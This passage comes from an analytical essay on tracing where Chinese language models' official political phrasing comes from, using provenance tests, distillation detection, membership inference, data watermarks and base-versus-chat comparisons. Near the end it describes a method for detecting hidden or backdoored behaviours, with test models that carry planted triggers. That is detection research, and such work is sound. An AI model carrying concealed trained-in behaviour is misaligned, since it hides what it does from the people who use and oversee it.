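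5. Declare *f* the parent only if the test rejects every one of these null hypotheses.

The fourth step uses a z-test, a standard way to compare two proportions. Because running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and requires the *k*-th to be no greater than 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1).

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from the platform Hugging Face. They mostly used a harder version of the test, in which the tester has no suspect and must pick the parent from a list. Precision is the share of the test's verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

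| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion weights | Recall, 1–4 billion weights | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall, under 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With one named model as the suspected source, precision was close to 100%. The test is weaker against a developer who deliberately disguises a model's origin, a case the researchers did not study.

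With more prompts, the test finds more parents but also produces more false positives, because it begins to detect faint similarities between unrelated models. Two developers who train on similar data can independently produce similar models, and the 5% significance level does not prevent the resulting errors, so the choice of controls is crucial. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller and more varied ones.

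This is a particular risk when the suspected parent model is Chinese. If an investigator compared a new model with Qwen and used only American models as controls, the two might agree unusually often only because both were trained on a lot of Chinese text. The controls should include other Chinese models known to be unrelated. These may be hard to find among companies that learn from one another's releases.

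A model may also be related to more than one other model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to this case by testing for a model that is significantly similar to the target, setting it aside, and repeating the test until no such model remains. The aim is a short list that contains every truly related model, with a chosen level of confidence.

### Recognising a teacher

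*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to identify a student model's teacher from the student's outputs, using students trained to summarise texts, answer questions and follow instructions. Shared n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, were an unreliable guide to the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as a tendency to use parts of speech in a certain order, were more informative. An official formulation is an n-gram, so this result counts against using it to identify a teacher.

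Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, improved on this by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and calculate ℓ, the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when a model is unlikely to write the text. Each answer's score is ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student), so a high score means the answer became more probable between the two versions, as expected if the developer trained the student on that teacher's outputs.

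The researchers first distilled 19 students themselves, so they knew the right answers. Their method identified the teacher every time, and in a further experiment it needed only 32 training examples. Measuring word overlap without comparing against an earlier version worked well when the teacher was a Llama model but was never right when the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers also tested seven released models known to descend from R1, six of them from DeepSeek. The method picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven.

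It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher. The researchers set a threshold using some of their 19 students and applied it to the rest, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. The threshold gave the right answer in 83% of cases if it had been set using other students of the same teacher, but in only 61% if the teacher was new. When the teacher was new and not among the candidates, the full procedure wrongly named a candidate as the teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

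Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, two months after R1. They used the November 2024 preview version for comparison and found that R1 was by far the best match. They treat this result as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. If the result is right, some of the official wording in an Alibaba model might come from DeepSeek, and a study that treated the two companies' models as independent evidence of Chinese policy would count the same source twice.

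The method failed to identify R1 for any of the seven models when the researchers used only R1's final answers and left out its reasoning. R1's censored answers about Taiwan also come without reasoning, so the test would be least likely to recognise R1 from this kind of text, though the researchers used maths prompts and did not try political ones.

### What official phrases add

Official phrases add little to these tests. A good sign of descent is a behavior found in the parent but not in unrelated models. Rawat and colleagues found one in OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual typographic characters so often that student models learn to do the same. Unrelated models use official formulations too, because a state has gone to great lengths to make everybody use them. For the same reason, Nikolić and colleagues leave out prompts with an obvious continuation. Any model that knows the phrase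 will finish it in the same way, whichever model it descends from.

A longer passage could be more useful. R1's answer on Taiwan covers "sacred territory", ties of blood and the certainty of reunification, in that order, over several sentences. If another model reproduced the whole paragraph word for word and also skipped its usual reasoning, descent from R1 would be a good explanation, provided that a search of official texts did not find the same paragraph. The party prescribed neither R1's arrangement of the phrases nor the missing reasoning, so both would be evidence of descent.

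Phrases are more useful as evidence once a general test has identified the parent model. An investigator can then ask the parent and the child the same political questions and, if the child was trained by distillation, also ask the child's earlier version from before distillation. If the phrases appear in the child and the teacher but not in the earlier version, the child probably acquired them through distillation. If a fine-tuned child uses them much more often than its parent, inheritance can't be the whole explanation, and the developer's own training data is worth examining.

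## The view that phrases alone cannot identify their cause

An official phrase looks the same whether a model learned it from the web, from its developer or from another model. A sceptic can therefore argue that counting phrases in a model's answers will never show where they came from:

1. A phrase can serve as a fingerprint, a feature that reveals a model's origin or training, only if investigators know its false-positive rate. This is how often the test would report a cause that was absent.
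2. To find that rate, they need to know how often an untreated model would produce the phrase. An untreated model is one made in the same way but without the suspected cause.
3. No untreated model exists for official formulations.
4. The frequency of a phrase in a model's answers therefore cannot identify its cause.

The first premise is stricter than it needs to be, because a believable upper limit on how often unrelated models produce the same output is enough. When Academia Sinica's chatbot named Fudan University's lab as its creator, nobody had measured how often unrelated models do this, but the rate is clearly tiny. We have no such limit for official political phrases, since unrelated models use them too.

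Most support for the other premises comes from copyright disputes. Authors who sue AI companies want to prove that a model was trained on their work. Many researchers have proposed doing this with membership inference, which uses a model's outputs, usually the probabilities it assigns to a text, to infer whether that text was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method can't give convincing evidence about a commercial model.

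They write the false-positive rate as Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*], where *f* is a model trained without the text *x*, *T* is the test's score, and *S* is the set of scores that count as a detection. The probability is over all the models the developer might have produced without *x*. Outsiders have only one model, don't know what else was in its corpus, and can't afford to train others.

Testing the same model on other texts does not reveal the chance of a false alarm on *x*. Suppose half of all models trained without *x* would still predict it well, but all of them would predict other unseen texts poorly. An outsider could then test one model on thousands of unseen texts without a false alarm, even though the chance of a false alarm on *x* is one half.

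The sceptic's case is stronger for official phrases than for copyrighted texts. A copyright holder wants to know whether a model saw a text at all. A large model has almost certainly seen "sacred territory" many times, so investigators want to know whether the developer also encouraged its use. A model whose developer had not done so would know the phrase too.

### Comparison texts

Researchers often estimate the false-positive rate from texts that a model can't have seen because they appeared after the company finished collecting data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that this can be misleading. They separated the supposedly seen texts from the unseen ones in eight published test sets without using any language model's output.

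One set, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the older articles at a 5% false-positive rate. A simple classifier using only the words in each article identified 94.7%, and checking the dates mentioned in the text identified 52.3%. An attack could therefore do well on this test by recognising old articles, without detecting anything about the model's training.

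Even a small difference in date can change which phrases appear in a set of texts. In a set of scientific papers from two consecutive months, the later papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term linked to a conference deadline.

Later work has mostly borne out these criticisms. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched seen and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where they could, on quality and date. A classifier given only the words then did no better than chance at telling them apart. The best of 18 attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen seen text above a randomly chosen unseen one. When they deliberately mismatched the texts again, some scores changed by as much as 0.42.

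Attacks that compare the model with many others trained for the purpose need more compute, and they also have limits. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that such attacks can succeed on pretrained models of up to a billion weights, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

Comparisons between official and ordinary phrases have the same weakness. The two sets that Waight and colleagues used also differed greatly in how common and how predictable the phrases were. If a model handles the sets differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

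### Random markers and public slogans

The second premise has an important exception. A publisher who plants a random marker in a text before anyone collects it can calculate the false-positive rate without an untreated model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The test works as follows:

1. Draw the marker *x* at random from *N* equally likely candidates, publish it and keep the others private.
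2. Once the model is available, rank all *N* candidates by how probable the model finds them.
3. Conclude that the model trained on the marked text only if *x* is among the top *k*.

If the model never saw *x*, its training did not depend on which marker was drawn. Each of the *N* candidates was then equally likely to be the marker, and only *k* of them can be in the top *k*, so the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*, or 1% with 1,000 candidates and *k* = 10. This holds whatever else was in the corpus and however oddly the model behaves.

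Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, used random character sequences and lookalike letters as markers. They also treated hashes, the random-looking strings that programs compute from files, as natural markers. They could reliably detect hashes in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, if the hashes occurred at least 90 times.

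A marker can also look like ordinary prose. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes invented facts as markers, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina", which a model can still recall when questioned after post-training. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even when the marked text is fully paraphrased.

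Like these markers, a slogan is fixed and distinctive, but the test fails for slogans because they aren't chosen at random. The party picks wording that fits its earlier wording, so a model that knows party language might rank the official version first even if it had never seen that slogan. Publishing a slogan also changes the rest of the corpus, which breaks the assumption that the model's training doesn't depend on which wording was chosen.

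Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second problem with Harry Potter. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him. A party's propaganda department intends its slogans to spread in this way, so a developer could delete every state media page from the training data and still have the slogans from other sites.

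The wordings that Xi Jinping tried in 2014, such as "equal emphasis on development and security", are not suitable as unused candidates, because he had already used them in speeches and the party did not choose among them at random. Newspapers then repeated the adopted wording heavily, so a model's preference for it suggests that the model learned from text written after the choice, but does not show whose text it was.

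A long passage that a model reproduces word for word can also be good evidence, even without a random marker. Zhang and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly |*P*|/|*U*|, where |*P*| is the number of prompts tried and |*U*| is the number of plausible, roughly equally likely continuations. Most news reports could continue in so many ways that an exact match is very unlikely to be chance. Official formulations are designed to leave few alternatives, which makes a chance match more likely.

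Even a perfect marker would only show that a text was in the training data. If the *People's Daily* hid random numbers in its articles and a DeepSeek model reproduced them, DeepSeek might have chosen the newspaper deliberately or collected its articles in a general crawl of the web.

### Rebuilding a phrase from its pattern

A model may also produce a phrase that it has not memorized. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) divides the texts that the open Pythia models reproduce word for word into three groups. Recitation covers texts with at least six copies in the training corpus, reconstruction covers texts that follow a predictable pattern, and recollection covers the rest. A model can perfectly reconstruct a text that never appeared in its training data.

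They looked for only two kinds of pattern, short repeated sequences and sequences that count upwards, so applying the idea to slogans goes beyond their evidence. But official language also has many patterns. Chinese officials use much the same sentence about Tibet as about Taiwan, and a model that had learned the sentence about Tibet and China's claim to Taiwan could produce the sentence about Taiwan by changing the name.

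Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how well models complete text deleted from their training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the corpus and retrained the models from scratch.

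The retrained models still completed as many as 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, the models completed about 1%. The researchers searched the corpus for some of the sequences that the models could still complete after the first deletion, and found near-copies of every one. After the stricter filtering, the sequences that the models could complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

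So most of these completions depended on nearly identical text, and few came from a pattern alone. Both could help a model complete official formulations, which recur in slightly different sentences, as software licences do. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on the open model OLMo 2 1B and found that licences were especially common among the texts the model had memorized.

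These experiments also show that the third premise is too sweeping, since the retrained models are untreated models. A researcher could delete every document containing "sacred territory" from an open corpus, train a small model on the rest, and count how often it still produced the phrase. The count probably wouldn't be zero. However, testing whether DeepSeek installed the phrase requires a different control, a model trained on DeepSeek's full corpus with the same post-training minus any political examples. Only DeepSeek could make that model.

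### What a count is worth

The likelihood ratio shows how much depends on the missing control. It is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 10 makes the odds of the first explanation ten times higher, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Take an invented example in which a model uses an official phrase in 60 of 100 answers. If its developer encouraged the phrase in post-training, an investigator would expect it in 65% of answers. If the corpus alone is responsible, the expected rate is *p*. For independent answers, the ratio in favour of post-training is

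(0.65/*p*)⁶⁰ × (0.35/(1 − *p*))⁴⁰

The first factor covers the answers that contain the phrase, and the second covers those that don't.

| Rate expected from the corpus alone | Likelihood ratio for post-training |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 4.4 |
| 45% | 54 |
| 40% | 1,900 |
| 20% | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The count from the same 100 answers is uninformative if the assumed corpus-only rate is 55%, but overwhelming evidence if it is 20%. An investigator doesn't need to know the rate exactly, because any rate below 40% would make a strong case, but the count gives no reason to think the rate is that low.

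Published data show the same sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found propaganda features in 82 of R1's 1,200 Simplified Chinese answers and 58 of o3-mini-high's. If the corpus alone would give R1 the same rate as o3-mini-high, 4.83%, and an additional cause would raise it to the rate observed in R1, the likelihood ratio in favor of that cause is about 100. But DeepSeek's corpus may well contain more mainland text than OpenAI's. If that raised the corpus-only rate to just 6%, the ratio would be about 2.

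The ratio also compares only the explanations the investigator has thought of. If the model in the invented example had learned from a teacher that used the phrase in 65% of its answers, inheritance would predict the same count as post-training. The ratio for those two explanations would be 1, however many answers the investigator collected.

### Answers that are not independent

The formula multiplies the evidence from each answer as if the answers were independent. Suppose the 100 answers came from ten questions asked ten times each, and for each question the model used the phrase either every time or never. The investigator would then have only ten independent observations, six of them with the phrase. With a corpus-only rate of 20%, the ratio would fall from 2 × 10¹⁶ to about 43.

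Real answers usually fall between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent answers is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* is the number per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 100 answers count as about 18 independent ones, which gives a ratio of roughly 940. Pan and Xu asked most of their models 145 questions, 100 times each. At the same correlation, those 14,500 answers would count as about 290.

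Asking more varied questions helps, but all the answers come from one model, and models trained in similar ways may differ in how often they use a phrase. Suppose post-training could lead to any rate between 50% and 80%, and the corpus alone to any rate between 0% and 100%, with every rate in each range equally likely. An observed rate of 60% would favour post-training by a ratio of about 3.3. Another ten thousand answers would measure the model's rate more precisely but leave that ratio almost unchanged. Only evidence about other models could narrow the two ranges.

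### Contrasts in place of a control

The best reply to the sceptic is to compare phrases, models or stages of training that should differ if one explanation is right and match if another is, rather than judging a count in isolation. A good comparison lets investigators measure the corpus-only rate instead of assuming it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with an unusually good control in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, settings and training order for its OLMo 2 models. The researchers repeated a late stage of pretraining, 50 billion tokens long, for the version with a billion weights. They paired documents, nearly all of them real texts, by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each of the 7,814 pairs to insert into the training data. The control was the institute's own model, trained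 on the same data without the insertions.

Even with this twin, the researchers could identify only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate. But 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Small differences can therefore add up to strong evidence across a well-matched set, even when they reveal little about any one document.

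The matched pairs of papers mattered as much as the twin model. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out of the training data also became more probable, by 0.042 in average log-probability per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. The papers they had included gained only a further 0.023. Comparing the two models without the matched papers would have mostly measured the effect of related text. The same could happen with slogans, since a model trained on more party documents will probably assign a higher probability to any party sentence, including ones that were not in its training data.

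A less exact control can still be useful. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 pairs instead of 13 when the control was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the version of the model saved before the stage began. Outsiders are most likely to have a control like the second, a model from before the training they want to study. For example, *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven base models with the chat models made from them.

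The sceptic is right that raw counts of official phrases cannot identify their cause, but the argument does not rule out inference from comparisons between phrases. Investigators cannot, however, randomly assign which phrases a developer teaches its model. A company that teaches its model official wording will presumably concentrate on the phrases that matter most to the party, and state media are likely to have repeated those phrases most often. Because a model would also be most likely to learn these phrases from the web, investigators have to compare them with others that were equally common in the corpus.

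## Comparing models before and after post-training

If R1 writes "sacred territory" because the phrase is common in its pretraining corpus, its base model should already use it when Taiwan comes up. If DeepSeek added the habit in post-training, the base model should use the phrase much less. Either result is consistent with inheritance, which can happen at either stage. Anyone can make this comparison when a company releases both the base model and the post-trained version.

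Nobody seems to have published a count of official formulations in a model's output before and after post-training. The closest studies compare political preferences, ordinary vocabulary or activity inside the network. They suggest that post-training changes political behaviour a great deal in at least one Chinese model, but they provide less evidence about where the official wording comes from.

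### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent, of Duke University, compared seven base models with the chat models their developers made from them. Three are Western: Mistral 7B from France, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 8B. The other four are Chinese: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu AI's GLM 4 9B.

The researchers prepared 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries, with blanks for the names. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the defenders shoot it down, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other says the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably, A or B.

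They did not need a written answer, because they could read the probabilities that the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token. For a pair that includes China, the score is

½ × [log(P(A)/P(B)) with China as A + log(P(B)/P(A)) with China as B]

Any tendency to answer "A" raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. A score of 0 means no preference. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

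Irrelevant details of wording can also affect a model's answer, so the researchers asked a second question about every dispute: which country had acted less justifiably? A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and the other country for the second. The main analysis keeps a dispute only if the answer switched in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. This coherence filter left 31 of the 79 disputes.

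The filter doesn't seem to affect the results much, even if it favors the disputes with the most dramatic effects. A looser threshold of 50% keeps 75 disputes and leaves the direction of the effects unchanged, while a threshold of 90% keeps only 18 and moves Qwen's chat model from +2.91 to +3.05.

The Chinese models had these scores when the researchers asked in English:

| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
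|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.15), but its chat model favoured China by about 18 to 1. The three Western families all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In six of the seven families, all except Yi, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's nationality.

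Only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training. Baichuan's final score is not significantly different from zero, and GLM went from quite hostile to almost neutral. These results are therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies all train their models to favour China.

### How firm the result is

Six out of seven families moving the same way is also weak evidence of a general pattern. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the changes gives p = 0.032, but Qwen alone accounts for more than a third of the total change.

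Some of the individual scores are doubtful too. Bladon and Bent define "compliance" as the total probability that a model gives to the two permitted answers. In English it was 0.55 for Llama's chat model, 0.09 for Mistral's chat model and 0.0004 for Mistral's base model, so Mistral's base score compares two answers that the model would hardly ever give. GLM's base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Without the Mistral and GLM families, four of the remaining five moved in the expected direction, and the same test gives p = 0.375.

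Low compliance can also result from how a model formats its answers. GLM's chat model begins its answers with a new line, and Yi's often begins with an opening bracket, as in "(A)". The researchers at first found almost no probability on the two letters for either model, which could easily have been mistaken for a refusal to answer. When they supplied the new line or the bracket, compliance rose above 0.9. The correction also reversed Yi's result, which had seemed to show a move towards China, like those of the other Chinese models.

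The change in Qwen is much harder to attribute to the wording of the prompt. Only the chat models' prompt opened with a sentence acknowledging valid views on both sides, but removing it from that prompt or adding it to the base models' prompt made little difference. Qwen also favoured China under three other wordings of the question. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score from +3.09 to +1.37, which is still odds of about 4 to 1 in China's favour.

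Another test replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most (+0.88) and "Bretherland" least (−1.03). Because Zhaodong is invented, Qwen can't have been repeating a sentence about it, but it may still have generalised from text about China.

But the preference was much weaker when Qwen gave its reasoning before choosing. The researchers asked for one or two sentences of reasoning followed by a letter, and collected 60 such answers from each model. Qwen chose China and the other country almost equally often, because it tended to choose B whether or not B was China. Its underlying probabilities still favoured China, but by only 2.3 to 1. Bladon and Bent count this as support for their main result, since the direction is the same. Someone reading only Qwen's answers might not have noticed any preference.

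### Why the corpus may still matter

*It's the humans, not the data* found that a preference in Qwen became visible only after post-training. Despite the study's title, this result is compatible with that of Waight and colleagues, who found that further pretraining on scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to China.

They also measure different things. A model could call Taiwan "sacred territory" and still answer that China was wrong to shoot down an aircraft, or it could take China's side in every dispute without using any official phrases. Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where they expected Chinese companies' preferences to be strongest. These subjects have the most official wording, so the study provides no direct evidence about the phrases.

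A base model can also have a tendency that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. It has learned to continue many kinds of document, and a question with two lettered answers looks like an exam. Given the opening of a *People's Daily* editorial about the same aircraft, it would probably take China's side. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule out such hidden tendencies. They think the contrast within the Qwen family suggests that post-training created the preference, but they don't extend this conclusion to models in general.

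### Teaching a phrase or bringing it out

Post-training can make an official phrase more common in two ways. It can teach the model wording it did not know, or it can make the model more likely to use wording it learned in pretraining. A simplified formula shows the difference. Suppose a base model answers a question by continuing as one of several kinds of writer, *s*. The probability that it uses a phrase is then

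P(phrase) = Σ P(*s*) × P(phrase | *s*)

where the sum runs over the kinds of writer. Post-training that teaches the phrase raises P(phrase | *s*). Post-training that brings it out raises P(*s*) for the writers who already use it.

In a hypothetical example, a base model answers questions about Taiwan like a Chinese official 2% of the time. Officials use a certain phrase in 80% of their answers and everyone else uses it in 1%, so the base model's overall rate is 2.6%. If post-training makes the model answer like an official 60% of the time, the rate rises to 48%, even if the phrase appears in none of the post-training examples. An investigator who saw only the two rates might conclude that the developer had taught the model the phrase.

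Post-training can install an official phrase by supplying the wording or by bringing out wording the base model already knew, and the two routes leave different evidence. If it took the second route, an investigator who searched the post-training data for the phrase might find nothing. The second route is probably more common for well-known phrases, since a large model already knows them. An investigator can check by giving the base model the opening of an official document. If the model fluently produces the phrase, post-training did not need to supply the wording.

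A near-neutral base model can still determine what post-training produces. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied cognitive biases in two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. One was belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether an argument seems valid. On one measure of this bias, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). After each had received its own fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

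The researchers infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then makes visible or modifies, although these scores alone suggest that fine-tuning caused the difference. To test the cause, they fine-tuned each base model on both sets of instructions, three times with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models that shared a base were more alike than models that shared instructions, whereas the reverse should have been true if the instructions had caused the biases.

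The same thing could have happened in Qwen, whose base model also looked neutral. But cognitive biases may not behave like political ones, and OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text. The researchers also fine-tuned both with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and so might preserve more of pretraining's influence. They did find a similar pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned.

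*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of political opinions, gives more weight to the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two public datasets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

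The same base model expressed different opinions depending on which of the two datasets it was trained on. On immigration, WildChat made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer. Alpaca made it only one point more likely to give a neutral answer, but 15 points more likely to give a supportive one. Most of the change came early in training. With WildChat, the Llama model had almost reached its peak neutrality after 9% of the training.

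Standard preference training changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. When they created pairs with clearly opposed values, preference training could change the model's position. A company that wanted to promote an official phrase through preference training would presumably need pairs in which one answer uses it and the other doesn't. Ordinary helpfulness ratings might have little effect unless raters happened to see many such pairs.

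The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because fine-tuning examples can quickly teach a model which position to take, while susceptibility to dozens of reasoning errors may depend on much more of what it has learned. Official phrases probably depend on both stages of training, with fine-tuning teaching the position and pretraining supplying the words. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to isolate the contribution of pretraining.

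The swap that Itzhak and colleagues used would be a good way to test this. Researchers could write examples that defend the Chinese government's position on Taiwan without official wording, then fine-tune two base models on them, one pretrained on a lot of Chinese state text and one on very little. If only the first began to write "sacred territory", the phrase must have come from pretraining. If neither did, the developer of a model that uses the phrase probably had to supply examples containing it.

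### Words before and after post-training

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines how a model talks about itself, comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B on questions about introspection. It includes a count of the kind that would be useful for official phrases.

| Word | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| experience | 15% | 35% |
| understanding | 16% | 34% |
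| philosophy | under 9% | 34% |
| existence | under 9% | 27% |

The first two words were already fairly common in the base model's answers, and post-training roughly doubled their rates. The other two were below 9%, too low for the study to distinguish a real habit from noise. Any base model knows the word "philosophy", so post-training did not teach it to Qwen. Likewise, if an official phrase is rare in a base model's answers and common in the chat model's, post-training may only have increased the use of a phrase the base model already knew.

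The two versions also received different prompts. The chat model's prompt included the special formatting that marks a user's turn. This formatting made the base model produce gibberish, so the base model got a plain question instead. Some of the difference in their answers may come from the format. A fairer test would first show the base model a few questions with answers, so that it continued in the same style. Anyone testing questions about Taiwan this way would have to choose the example answers carefully, because official language in them would encourage the model to produce more of it.

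### Political content at both stages

The Qwen result looks quite different from what Ceron and colleagues found in Olmo 3, whose base model already took the same side on policy issues as its post-trained versions.

Olmo 3's post-training data contains little political text, but that text leans further left than the political text in its pretraining corpus. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining text, 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. On five of the eight issues studied, the example answers take a significantly stronger position than the pretraining text. A small dataset can therefore push a model more strongly in the same direction as its pretraining text.

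The researchers measured the models' own positions using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement in 72 forms and collected 30 answers to each form. The correlation between the training data's positions and the model's was 0.92 for the base model and its main corpus, 0.96 after fine-tuning on example answers and 0.93 after preference training. They conclude that pretraining had already established the match between data and model.

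I doubt that the correlations can show this. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how large they are. If all of the base model's opinions were ten times weaker, the correlation would be the same. Base models did express weaker opinions, partly because they follow instructions poorly. Bladon and Bent measured the size of a preference, so they could find a large change where a correlation would show almost none.

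The datasets are also too similar to separate the effects of the two stages. All of them lean the same way on every issue, and the average correlation between the four pretraining corpora is 0.96. Olmo 3's opinions would probably match Falcon's corpus, which it never trained on, nearly as well as its own. The study also has data from both stages for only one family of models.

In Olmo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing political tendency without changing its direction. In Qwen, the direction changed too, or at least became visible. A company's intentions might explain the difference, but so might the subjects, the languages of the two corpora or how the researchers asked their questions.

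### Comparing activity inside the models

Questions reveal a tendency only if they prompt the model to show it. Researchers with access to the weights can instead examine a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes text.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for subjects that a model handles in an unusual way. Their method needs a suspect model and a reference model, for example a base model from the same family. It works as follows:

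1. Give the suspect thousands of ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the reference model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Give both models new prompts on many subjects and measure how much their activations still differ.
4. Rank the subjects by the size of the difference.

In the second step, the training minimises the average over prompts *x* of Σ ‖*r*(*x*) − *s*(*x*)‖², where *r*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) are the two models' activations and the sum runs over the layers. The reference learns what the suspect does on ordinary requests, including most of how to act as an assistant. It doesn't learn how the suspect handles subjects missing from the prompts, so the difference between their activations remains large on those subjects.

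The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten test prompts, from everyday requests to politically sensitive questions about China. They expressed each group's difference in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. As a check, they applied the method to eight models in which they or others had planted a hidden behaviour. One of these quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter.

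| Model | Behaviour | Difference in angle | Difference in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight test models | Planted | 7.0 to 205 | 4.8 to 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitive questions about China | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Sensitive questions about China | 0.9 | 1.8 |

For Qwen, the questions about China ranked first among the 518 groups. When the researchers compared Llama 2's base and chat models in the same way, these questions fell below the average. This is fairly good evidence that something in Qwen's post-training affected how it handles Chinese politics in particular. More controls would strengthen the evidence, since Meta had little reason to give Llama 2 any special training on China.

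DeepSeek's result is too weak to support much. The questions about China were in the top 5% of groups but outside the top ten, and they passed the usual threshold of 1.6 on only one of the two measures. The model is also early and much smaller than R1, so even a stronger result would not have shown how R1 learned its sentence about Taiwan.

Haselhorst and colleagues decline to infer intention from these differences because, they write, comparing a base model with a chat model can't distinguish behaviour that a company installed on purpose from other effects of post-training. But one passage in their appendix expresses "high confidence" that Qwen's behaviour was "deliberately post-trained in", which the experiment can't establish. The appendix is also inconsistent about whether the suspect was the base model or the chat model.

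The method measures activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A large difference on an official phrase could mean that Qwen was about to refuse, change the subject or recite the party's position. An investigator would still have to read the answers to tell which.

### A feature for the government's position

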